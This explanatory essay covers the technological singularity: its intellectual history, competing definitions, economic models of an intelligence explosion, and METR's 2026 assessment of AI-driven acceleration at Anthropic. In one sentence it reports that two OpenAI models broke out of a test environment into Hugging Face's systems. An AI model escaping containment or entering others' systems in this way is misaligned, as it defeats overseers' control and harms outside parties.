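# The technological singularity: when AI might surpass human intelligence, and why people fear it

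## What do people mean by the singularity and by AI surpassing human intelligence?

The technological singularity is a hypothesised time when artificial intelligence (AI) exceeds human intelligence and further progress becomes too fast or too strange for people to foresee. In most versions of the idea, once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, they can produce more capable successors, which can produce better ones again. This is called recursive self-improvement, and if AI improves AI at a growing rate, the result is an intelligence explosion. Some people hope the singularity will end disease and scarcity, while others fear an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

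For decades, few people besides some mathematicians, philosophers and science-fiction writers discussed the singularity. By the summer of 2026, the heads of some leading AI companies were using the word to describe the present. The word has gained several meanings since the 1950s, so people who give different dates for the singularity may be referring to different events.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

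The earliest use of "singularity" that later writers cite is in *John von Neumann*, a 1958 obituary of the mathematician, who helped found computer science and had died the year before. His friend Ulam recalled in it a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not continue in its familiar form. Ulam was paraphrasing the conversation, and the sentence does not mention intelligent machines. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge thought that von Neumann was still talking about normal progress.

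The statistician I. J. Good brought machines into the idea. In a 1965 passage that Vinge quotes, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good expected such a machine to set off an intelligence explosion. He thought it would be the last invention people need make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) also wrote that human survival depended on building one early. He guessed that the first would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which looks like a good guess today, but he declined to guess about the later machines that other machines would design.

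Vinge defined the singularity as the point where "our models must be discarded". People forecast by imagining what people like themselves will do with new tools, and that method fails if cleverer minds than ours are driving events. He considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it the future would hold only a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed. A science fiction writer himself, he saw that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology may do, were running into "an opaque wall across the future". He thought superhuman intelligence might come from AI, from large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, from links between person and computer so close that the pair counted as superhuman, or from biologists improving the brain itself. He said he would be surprised if the singularity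 came before 2005 or after 2030.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the idea famous and changed it again. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, described a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. His argument rests on long exponential trends, above all the falling price of computing, more than on any single invention. In the 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil defines "the Singularity" as people merging with AI through extra layers of virtual neurons in the cloud, which he expects around 2045. In Good's account, the machine leaves human intelligence far behind, whereas Kurzweil expects the people who merge with AI to advance with it.

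### Three parts that come apart

The word has so many versions that some critics doubted it had a coherent meaning. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Amnon Eden (2016), who co-edited a collection of essays by supporters and critics of the idea, found that the careful versions have acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence in common.

Acceleration is a rising rate of growth in some quantity, such as computing power per dollar or economic output. Superintelligence now usually means AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Eden uses the term more broadly, for any mind, including an enhanced human's, that is so far beyond ours that an IQ score is no longer a useful measure of it. Discontinuity is a turning point past which people cannot understand or foresee events. Eden compares this to the event horizon of a black hole, which hides whatever happens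 inside it from observers outside.

A person can accept some of these ideas and reject others. Eden's best example is the physicist Eric Chaisson, who measures the complexity of galaxies, living things and aeroplanes by roughly how much energy flows through each gram of them per second. He finds that complexity has risen ever faster over cosmic history, so he accepts acceleration. He also accepts that something more intelligent than us may come after us. But he rejects the idea of a break, arguing that on a cosmic scale this step need be no more important than earlier ones, such as the emergence of other complex systems.

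Other combinations are just as possible. Von Neumann's remark, as Ulam reported it, describes acceleration and a break but not superintelligence. One could also expect superintelligence without acceleration. AI might improve at a steady pace and eventually pass the best human minds, much as it earlier passed the average chess player. An argument against one part therefore doesn't refute the others. For example, machines might still surpass human intelligence even if computing can't keep getting cheaper at the old rate.

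Discontinuity is the least precise of the three. Eden includes accounts in which the turning point takes a few hours and others in which it takes decades, and a break that lasts decades is hard to tell apart from fast change. He also warns that "singularity" covers two nearly opposite events: the arrival of superintelligent machines, which writers often treat as a threat, and the amplification of human intelligence, which they usually treat as a triumph. Kurzweil's hopes and Vinge's fears about "the singularity" don't contradict each other, since they are partly about different things.

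### Surpassing people at what?

"AI surpassing human intelligence" is no more precise. It can refer to at least five milestones, which may not be reached together or in a fixed order.

The lowest standard is passing a test. The best known is Alan Turing's, in which a machine has to pass for a person in a typed conversation. Tests give a clear result, but it often shows less than people hoped. Eden recounts that most experts in the 1970s did not expect a machine to play top-level chess soon, and that once machines did, people stopped regarding it as a sign of general intelligence. Vinge reckoned in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get full marks on any written intelligence test, but nobody concluded from this that the singularity had come.

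Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do about the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do, though definitions vary. In an interview with Science Friday, Kurzweil described it as the stage where "basically a computer can do anything a human can do". Eden reports a weaker usage among experts, in which AI only has to challenge humans across a "sufficiently wide" range of capabilities. Two forecasters who expect the same progress over the next ten years could predict dates for AGI that are years apart because they disagree about how wide that range must be.

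Automating all jobs is a further step that depends partly on social factors. Many jobs require physical as well as mental work. Even where a machine could do the work, an employer has to buy it, reorganise around it and trust it, and customers or the law may require a person. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) makes the similar point that an intelligence explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to change daily life.

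Automating AI research requires much less breadth than AGI. A system could do all the work of an AI laboratory's staff and still be unable to do other work, such as negotiating a lease. Automating AI research may still be the most important milestone for the singularity, because recursive self-improvement depends on it. Forecasters divide it further. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines an Automated Coder milestone, which arrives when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. Its Superhuman AI Researcher milestone arrives when the company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

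Superintelligence, the highest of the five, can also mean two things. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours that runs much faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different kind. Speed alone may not turn the first into the second. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight.

A claim that AI has surpassed human intelligence needs to state the range of tasks it covers. By August 2026, Axios reported, OpenAI's model Astra had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, which very few people alive could do. Suppose a system with the same mathematical ability worked in an accounts office and chased invoices that clients had already paid, forgot what a supplier agreed to last week, and built the monthly report from the wrong quarter's figures.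 It would be far better than the office manager at proving theorems but worse at running the office. Whether it is more intelligent overall depends on how much weight one gives to each kind of work, and no fact about the machine settles that.

Some critics reject the whole idea of AI surpassing human intelligence. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, argue that humans and machines can't be placed on a single scale of intelligence, so it makes no sense to ask which is more intelligent. In a related criticism, the philosopher Vincent Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, observes that Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom seem to treat intelligence as one-dimensional without discussing it at any length. The objection works against claims that AI will "surpass" humans without saying at what, but it has less force once the tasks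 are named. If a machine beats every person at every task on a list, it comes out ahead however the tasks are weighted, so no single scale is needed. Good's definition is clear in this way, though very demanding, because it covers *all* the intellectual activities of *any* person.

### Trained, not written

A person could settle some of these questions about an ordinary computer program by reading its code. A programmer who makes tax software writes a rule for each income band, and anyone who doubts the final figure can trace it back through the rules. But the AI systems in this debate are mostly neural networks, which are huge collections of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Every connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Engineers write the code that lays out the units and adjusts the weights, but they do not choose the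 billions of weights themselves.

Training sets a network's weights. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, starts with random weights. The training program gives it a stretch of text with the next word missing, such as "The capital of France is", and the network assigns a probability to every word that might follow. At first "Paris" gets almost none. The program then calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value for each weight would have made "Paris" more likely, and shifts the weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Later stages of training favour answers that people or automatic checks have scored well. By the end, the network can complete the sentence and can also draft a contract or write software, though no engineer wrote rules for either. The developer then keeps the weights fixed. As Riemer and Peter explain, the model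 that customers use does not learn while it runs, and making a smarter one requires another training run.

This is the source of opacity. A system is opaque when people can see its outputs but cannot explain why it produced them. Müller points out that automated decisions are often opaque to the person they affect, such as an applicant whose credit card the bank refuses. With machine learning, they are typically opaque to experts as well, who do not know which patterns in the data the system has used. The developer can print out every weight, but cannot tell from a list of several billion numbers why the system rejected the applicant. Interpretability research tries to explain a system's behaviour from its internal workings.

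Alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what people intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. Alignment is difficult because developers do not write a system's goals directly, just as they do not write its rules. They reward behaviour that looks right and hope the network has learned what they intended. "What people intend" is also ambiguous. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wants AI to act towards what humanity collectively wants in the long term, which is harder than obeying the user. *The Gentle Singularity*, his June 2025 essay, gives social media feeds as an example of misaligned AI, because they are very good at keeping people scrolling at the expense of what those people would want on reflection. Opacity and misalignment are separate conditions. An opaque system may behave exactly as its makers hoped, but they have a harder time checking.

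### Has it already begun?

On 25 July 2026 the podcast *Relentless* released an interview in which OpenAI's Sam Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Days earlier OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Elon Musk said much the same as Altman. But according to Axios, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said we are in the "foothills" of the singularity, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers the term "the AI exponential".

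Journalists then disagreed about what Altman was claiming. Zahn (2026), in ABC News's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, explained the threshold as AI that can improve itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in Fortune's *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, explained it as AI that surpasses humans. Brian Jackson, an analyst whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, instead required AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself, which he thought had not happened. Riemer and Peter went back to Vinge, required both self-improvement and superiority to humans, and found neither.

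Altman uses the term in a milder sense than most of these. In his 2025 essay he declared that "the takeoff has started", takeoff being the field's term for the moment when AI begins to improve itself. But he also wrote that the singularity "happens bit by bit", as each wonder becomes routine, and he called the use of AI tools in AI research only a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement. Fortune (2025) accordingly put him in the camp that expects a slow or fairly slow takeoff. He keeps acceleration and superintelligence from Eden's three parts but drops most of the discontinuity, which puts him close to Chaisson's position.

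Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasts this with Kurzweil's view of the singularity, which he describes as an unmistakable break in which machine intelligence overtakes humanity and progress becomes impossible to predict. By that standard, Altman's claim was premature, because in August 2026, as Axios noted, people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure.

Kurzweil's own text is less stark, however. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that the growth rates will stay finite and will "appear to rupture the fabric of human history" only to people without enhancements. Altman says the same kind of growth looks vertical when you look ahead and flat when you look back, but is "one smooth curve". The two men describe much the same curve, but Altman uses "singularity" for the climb, while Kurzweil reserves it for the part that looks vertical.

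The dispute over Altman's remark is partly about questions that evidence can answer, such as whether AI will come to do AI research without people and how fast things would then move. But Riemer and Peter agree that AI models already help to improve parts of the systems they run in, and Altman agrees that this is not the same as an AI rewriting itself unaided. On that point they differ mainly over whether to call the present arrangement the singularity, which no experiment can settle. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that "We are now in the early stages of this transition." Anyone who counts the early stages as the singularity could have announced it then, twenty-one years before Altman did.

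## Would AI that can do AI research set off an intelligence explosion?

If an AI company's systems could do all of its research, from choosing the experiments to writing the code, progress would probably speed up at first, because the company could run far more AI researchers than it ever had human ones. For this to become an intelligence explosion, progress would have to keep getting faster after that first jump. That happens only if AI systems get better at research faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find.

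### Good's argument

The idea predates the 1965 paper that made it known. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once a machine was "good enough", people could use it to design a better one, and that an explosion would then "clearly occur".

In Good's 1965 argument, an ultraintelligent machine outdoes people at every intellectual activity, including machine design, so it can design better machines than any person can. Since people designed the ultraintelligent machine, it can design a machine better than itself. The same reasoning applies to that better machine, and so on.

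The early steps are hard to fault, since they mostly follow from Good's definition. The weak point is "and so on", because Good's reasoning doesn't establish how much better the second machine would be than the first, or how long it would take to design. If each machine were a hundredth of a percent better than the last and took ten years to design, the sequence might never end, but progress would be too slow to count as an explosion.

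Good also assumed that the machine would do the design work. Earlier, Good (1962) had remarked that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and had suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

The 1959 version requires less of the machine than the 1965 one, because the machine only has to be good enough at design. That makes it more relevant today, since AI may automate AI research first.

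### Chalmers's reconstruction

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restated the argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI within centuries, that AI+ will follow within decades of AI, and that AI++ will follow within decades of AI+.

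Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a legal ban or simple lack of interest. Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, meaning that people, or the machines themselves, would decide against building a successor.

Chalmers supports the first premise by pointing out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it much faster. The second premise depends on how people make the first AI. Having children already produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve that method to produce geniuses. Copying a brain into software has a similar problem, because beyond a certain point a more exact copy is no cleverer. Machine learning is easier to extend,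 since developers can improve the algorithm or train for longer. Today's AI comes from machine learning, so the second premise looks stronger now than it did in 2010.

Only the third premise depends on an intelligence explosion. Chalmers supports it with what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the one that built it, the result after 49 generations is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original. But if the gains shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence levels off about 21% above where it began.

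Chalmers supports the first pattern with the example of Alan Turing. He says a fairly small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. The philosopher David Thorstad replies in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that this is a single observation from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and still much worse at designing computers. Both criticisms seem right, and the example can't support the thesis by itself. But Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

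Chalmers shows that the argument also works for any ability that helps to produce more of itself, so he doesn't need a single scale of intelligence, which Riemer and Peter deny exists. For example, if better programmers can build systems that program better still, programming ability could explode, and other abilities would follow to the extent that they correlate with it. An explosion in programming might therefore lead to one in science, but perhaps not in wisdom.

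### When does the feedback loop speed up?

Economists who study research have a standard model for whether the gains shrink. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) begins with a toy version, in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, its software is efficient enough that the same chips can run two such researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months. The workforce doubles each time, but the work needed for the next doubling triples, so progress keeps slowing.

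If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings last 2 months, 1.5 months, a little over 1 month and so on, and the whole infinite series takes eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the cases differ in whether the work needed for each doubling grows by more or less than a factor of two.

The general model is a single equation:

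g = k × L^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the quality of AI software, meaning everything that improves AI except more computing power. L is the amount of research labour, g is the growth rate of A, and k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. λ is usually lower because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.8, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about 43% unless more researchers make up for it.

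While people do the research, L depends on hiring. Once AI does it, L grows with A, because better software means more or better AI researchers on the same chips. Replacing L with A makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. If the two are equal, software keeps doubling at regular intervals.

If λ = 1 and β = 0.8, the growth rate varies as A^0.2, so each doubling takes 2^(−0.2), or about 0.87, times as long as the last. Infinitely many doublings would then take only 1/(1 − 0.87), or about 7.7, times as long as the first. If the first took three months, A would become infinite after about 23 months. No real software can do that, so the model must stop applying before then.

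Older arguments for the singularity often left β out. Chalmers quotes a 1996 version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, in which computing speed doubles after two years, then after one year, then after six months. If the intervals keep halving, they add up to four years. The equation gives this pattern if λ is 1 and ideas never get harder to find (β is 0). Yudkowsky later marked the article as obsolete.

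Thorstad's main objection is that ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the fish that remain are hard to catch. In the United States, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity about every two years, continued from 1971 to 2014 only because spending and staff rose enormously, while the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same decline, because it comes from the problem and not from whoever is working on it.

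He is probably right, but the model already includes a positive β, and progress in the worked example still accelerates. Moore's law can also serve as evidence for the other side. Eth and Davidson cite Davidson's earlier estimate that the price of computing halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, or about five times for graphics chips. They think these figures are somewhat too high, because mass production and practice also cut costs, and much of the money bought equipment instead of labour. Still, the returns stayed well above what a feedback loop would need, even as chip research became far less productive per researcher.

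There is a similar dispute over models of the whole economy. The economists Erdil and Besiroglu found that growth could accelerate without limit even with realistic figures for declining research productivity. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* replies that this result requires "a few mammoth assumptions", including that the spread of new knowledge can fully offset the diminishing returns from adding more workers and machines.

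### What if there are no more chips?

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and large experiments need large numbers of chips. Better software lets a company run more AI researchers but doesn't give it more chips. If half of the research input in the model is labour and the other half is a fixed stock of computing power, labour's exponent falls from 1 to 0.5, and the growth rate varies as A^(0.5−0.8), or A^(−0.3). Each doubling then takes about 1.23 times as long as the last, so the model no longer produces an explosion.

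The gap between the two cases soon becomes enormous. In this table the first doubling takes three months in both:

| | Labour only | Half labour, half fixed computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling compared with the last | 0.87 times as long | 1.23 times as long |
| First ten doublings (about a thousandfold improvement) | 17 months | 7.6 years |
| Next ten doublings | 4.3 months | 61 years |

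Thorstad illustrates the bottleneck problem with an example from computing. If a programmer can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm without limit but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the algorithm becomes at most ten times as fast. Similarly, if experiments take up a tenth of the time in AI research and can't be sped up, adding AI researchers can make the research at most ten times as fast.

The version in the table favours an explosion more than Thorstad's example does. With half the input fixed, a hundredfold increase in labour still raises the total research input tenfold, and a millionfold increase raises it a thousandfold, with no ceiling. Economists call this an elasticity of substitution of 1, meaning roughly that extra thinking can always replace missing experiments, though at a worsening rate. If the elasticity is lower, labour and chips are more like drivers and cars, and after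 a certain point another driver adds nothing. The research input then has a ceiling, and because ideas keep getting harder to find, progress must eventually slow, however good the returns to labour were at the start.

Eth and Davidson think AI researchers could find ways around the shortage. As software becomes more efficient, the same chips can run more experiments of a given size. Researchers can also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. With so much labour available, AI researchers could also check every experiment for bugs before running it and stop it as soon as the answer was clear.

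But more efficient software helps less if the most important experiments are the largest ones. If the best model needs most of a company's chips, the company can run only a few experiments of that size, and the next model will probably need most of the chips too. Past data come from laboratories where staff and computing power grew together, so they can't settle how serious this problem would be for a laboratory with hundreds of times as much labour and no extra chips.

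### Estimates of the returns

Researchers usually combine the exponents into one number, r, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. In the simple model, r is λ divided by β, and progress accelerates if r is above 1. The two worked examples have an r of 1.25 and about 0.63. r is useful because people can estimate it before AI does any of the research, by comparing the growth of software with the growth of human effort.

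Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* introduced new methods for estimating r, and Eth and Davidson report the results. The most relevant data are on image recognition from 2012 to 2022, when the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard halved about every nine months. Epoch AI measured research effort by counting how many people published papers in the field. Its median estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. For other kinds of software, its central estimates were 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the efficiency with which reinforcement learning uses data, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic puzzle. Most of these have little to do with current AI, but they show how much r varies by field.

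All of these figures come from periods when computing power was growing, so they may give researchers credit for improvements that more chips made possible. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, tried to correct for this and for several other differences between past research and a laboratory run by AI. Their corrections go in both directions:

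| Step | r after this step |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| No new scales of hardware, where easy gains were waiting | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

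The final estimate of 1.2 is only slightly above the threshold, and each step involves a good deal of judgement. Leaving out only the step for improvements after the main training lowers r to about 0.8, which is too low for an explosion. Leaving out only the step for new scales of hardware raises it to about 2.1. Davidson and Houlden therefore use a wide range, from 0.4 to 3.6, and estimate about a 60% chance that progress would at first accelerate.

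*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a less favourable estimate. It uses data from AI laboratories and treats computing power as about two-thirds of the research input. Holding the chips fixed then cuts the returns to about a third, which puts them below 1. The disagreement is mainly over how much chips contributed to software progress, and less over how fast software has improved.

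Davidson and Houlden then simulated what would happen after full automation. In their scenario, a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. They expect this to immediately make software progress about 8 times as fast, with a plausible range from 2 to 32. Their evidence includes a survey in which five AI researchers' answers imply a speed-up of 10 to 28 times. They chose a lower figure, partly because weaker AI systems will already have made some of the easy improvements.

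They also had to guess how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. By a common estimate, a person's brain performs about 10^24 operations while learning to do expert work. They assume that the first AI able to automate AI research will take about 10^28 to train, so matching human learning would make training 10,000 times as efficient. They think improvements beyond human learning are also possible, and estimate that software could improve by a factor of 10^6 to 10^16 in total.

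In about 60% of their simulations, AI makes at least three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, within one year. In about 20%, it makes at least ten years' worth. They give only about a 20% chance to an explosion faster than the median forecast in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they "don't put much faith in the specific numbers".

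Most of the speed in their middle case comes from the initial jump, not the feedback loop. With their median values, each doubling of software takes about 97% as long as the one before, which is too gradual to call an explosion. Even that acceleration ends about a sixth of the way to the limits of software, when r falls below 1. But if software accounts for half of recent AI progress, as they assume, software that improves 8 times as fast would make AI as a whole improve about 4 times as fast as it has recently. So for the first few years after automation, the size of the initial jump may matter more than whether r is 1.1 or 0.9.

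### What the model leaves out

The equation treats progress as smooth, but a company has to train a new model before it can use most improvements, and a large training run can take months. If every generation needed three months of training, doubling times could not keep shrinking below three months. The company could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs instead of improving its models. Davidson and Houlden tested a variant like this and found that their broad conclusion still held, though shortening the runs meant giving up some progress.

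They also hold the number of chips fixed, which makes their forecast cautious, since companies would presumably keep buying more. AI could also help design better chips. But making them requires mines, factories and power stations, and Thorstad doubts that anyone could make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight.

Data may be another bottleneck. AI systems can write their own practice problems in mathematics and check the answers, but they can't learn how patients will respond to a drug over five years just by thinking about it. The usual estimates combine the contributions of data and better algorithms, and *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes tests to separate them.

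Physical experiments limit AI software research less than they limit later uses of AI in fields such as chemistry, because most software work takes place inside computers. A laboratory might produce a brilliant AI chemist in a month and then wait a year for the results of its first experiments.

Davidson and Houlden's simulations also assume that nobody pauses to understand what the AI systems have built, check that it is safe or consider the legal risk. Chalmers would call such pauses defeaters.

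### Is explosive growth too much to believe?

Thorstad has further objections that do not depend on how fast ideas get harder to find. One is that growth runs into physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing in more of them makes circuits harder to cool. This is a strong objection to endless improvement in hardware, but a software explosion would take place on existing chips. Software has limits too, but Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop close to the highest possible intelligence. If the limits are far above human intelligence, they would eventually stop an explosion but would not prevent it from starting.

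Another objection is that intelligence does not grow in proportion to computing power. The number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times as intelligent, which Thorstad finds hard to believe. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

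How much this proves depends on the scale. In chess, for example, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about ten times as much. A program that gains 400 points every few years is therefore improving linearly by its rating but exponentially by its odds of winning. Chalmers concedes that for any measure of intelligence on which his argument works, there is almost certainly another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. Davidson and Houlden avoid part of this difficulty by measuring software by its usefulness for AI research, so that a "doubling" is worth as much as having twice as many AI researchers. But that makes it harder to say what ten doublings would mean for anything else.

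The computer scientist Toby Walsh argued in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2017) that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability to do it. A brilliant chess player, for example, may be a poor chess coach. This counts against expecting an explosion from general cleverness alone, but it applies less to AI that can do AI research, because there the task is to improve AI. The remaining question is whether the improvements come fast enough, which again depends on r.

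Walsh also pointed out that some problems are so hard that even exponential growth in computing power helps little. If adding one more stop to a delivery route doubles the work of finding the best route, a computer that is twice as fast can handle only one more stop. But delivery firms can manage with very good routes, and AI research can also make do with imperfect solutions. Walsh's point would rule out an explosion only if useful improvements to AI got harder at something like that rate, and Epoch AI's estimates for image recognition do not suggest that they have so far.

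Thorstad's most general objection is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and the claim here is that AI progress will keep accelerating until AI is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. World population seemed to be on a similar course for much of the twentieth century, and one famous model predicted it would become infinite by 2026, but its growth slowed. A few estimates of r, most from narrow fields and all from research by humans, are not strong evidence that AI progress would keep accelerating over many orders of magnitude.

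They may be enough to support a more modest claim, because progress can be rapid without continuing to accelerate. Eth and Davidson consider a case where r is 0.9, so progress slows from the start, but the first doubling takes only three days. AI would still make about five years of progress in the first year, at the rate they estimated in 2025, then about a year and a half in the second year and one year in the third.

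## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

AI already writes much of the code at leading companies and helps run their experiments, so progress may have begun to speed up. No company has reached the situation Davidson and Houlden simulated, in which AI does all of the research. Still, progress has probably sped up at Anthropic. Outside evaluators who spent eleven weeks there think its models are improving about twice as fast as they used to, mostly because of AI. But Anthropic has kept most of the evidence secret, and Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up of its own.

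### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, it tried to find out whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any change was due to AI. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, came out on 5 November.

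The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to a summary of the report, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews with staff and studied internal data on computing power, headcount, AI use and benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). It did not try the unreleased models itself.

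The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR found that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval makes the figure look more certain than it is. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR varied its assumption about how the difficulty of the tasks is spread, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its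 models were, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone who looks only at public models could see a single leap, when Anthropic's Mythos model arrived, and otherwise no change of pace. Newer internal models, which haven't been released, don't fit that pattern. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that they raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9.

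METR based its overall judgement on more than the index. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They limited this conclusion to "well-specified" tasks. Chan and Huamani (2026) explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that these are tasks a program or a language model can grade. Much of research can't be graded automatically, including decisions about which experiment to run next.

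METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher named hiring as probably the biggest. Another told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI's help they now try far more. Chan and Huamani quote METR's view that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

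### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. METR says the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing material. METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, holding Anthropic back, but outsiders can't see how it reached that conclusion.

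This weakens some findings more than others. Anyone can compare the scores of public models and see that Anthropic's started to rise faster in late 2025, but outsiders can't check METR's main reasons for thinking that AI is the cause, so they have to take the 80% largely on trust. Even full publication might not settle the question. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on how much AI had contributed.

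There are some reasons to trust METR's judgement. It took no payment from Anthropic and kept control of its methods and conclusions. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected substantial acceleration, so the evidence seems to have changed their minds. But METR needs the goodwill of AI companies to get this kind of access again. One team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

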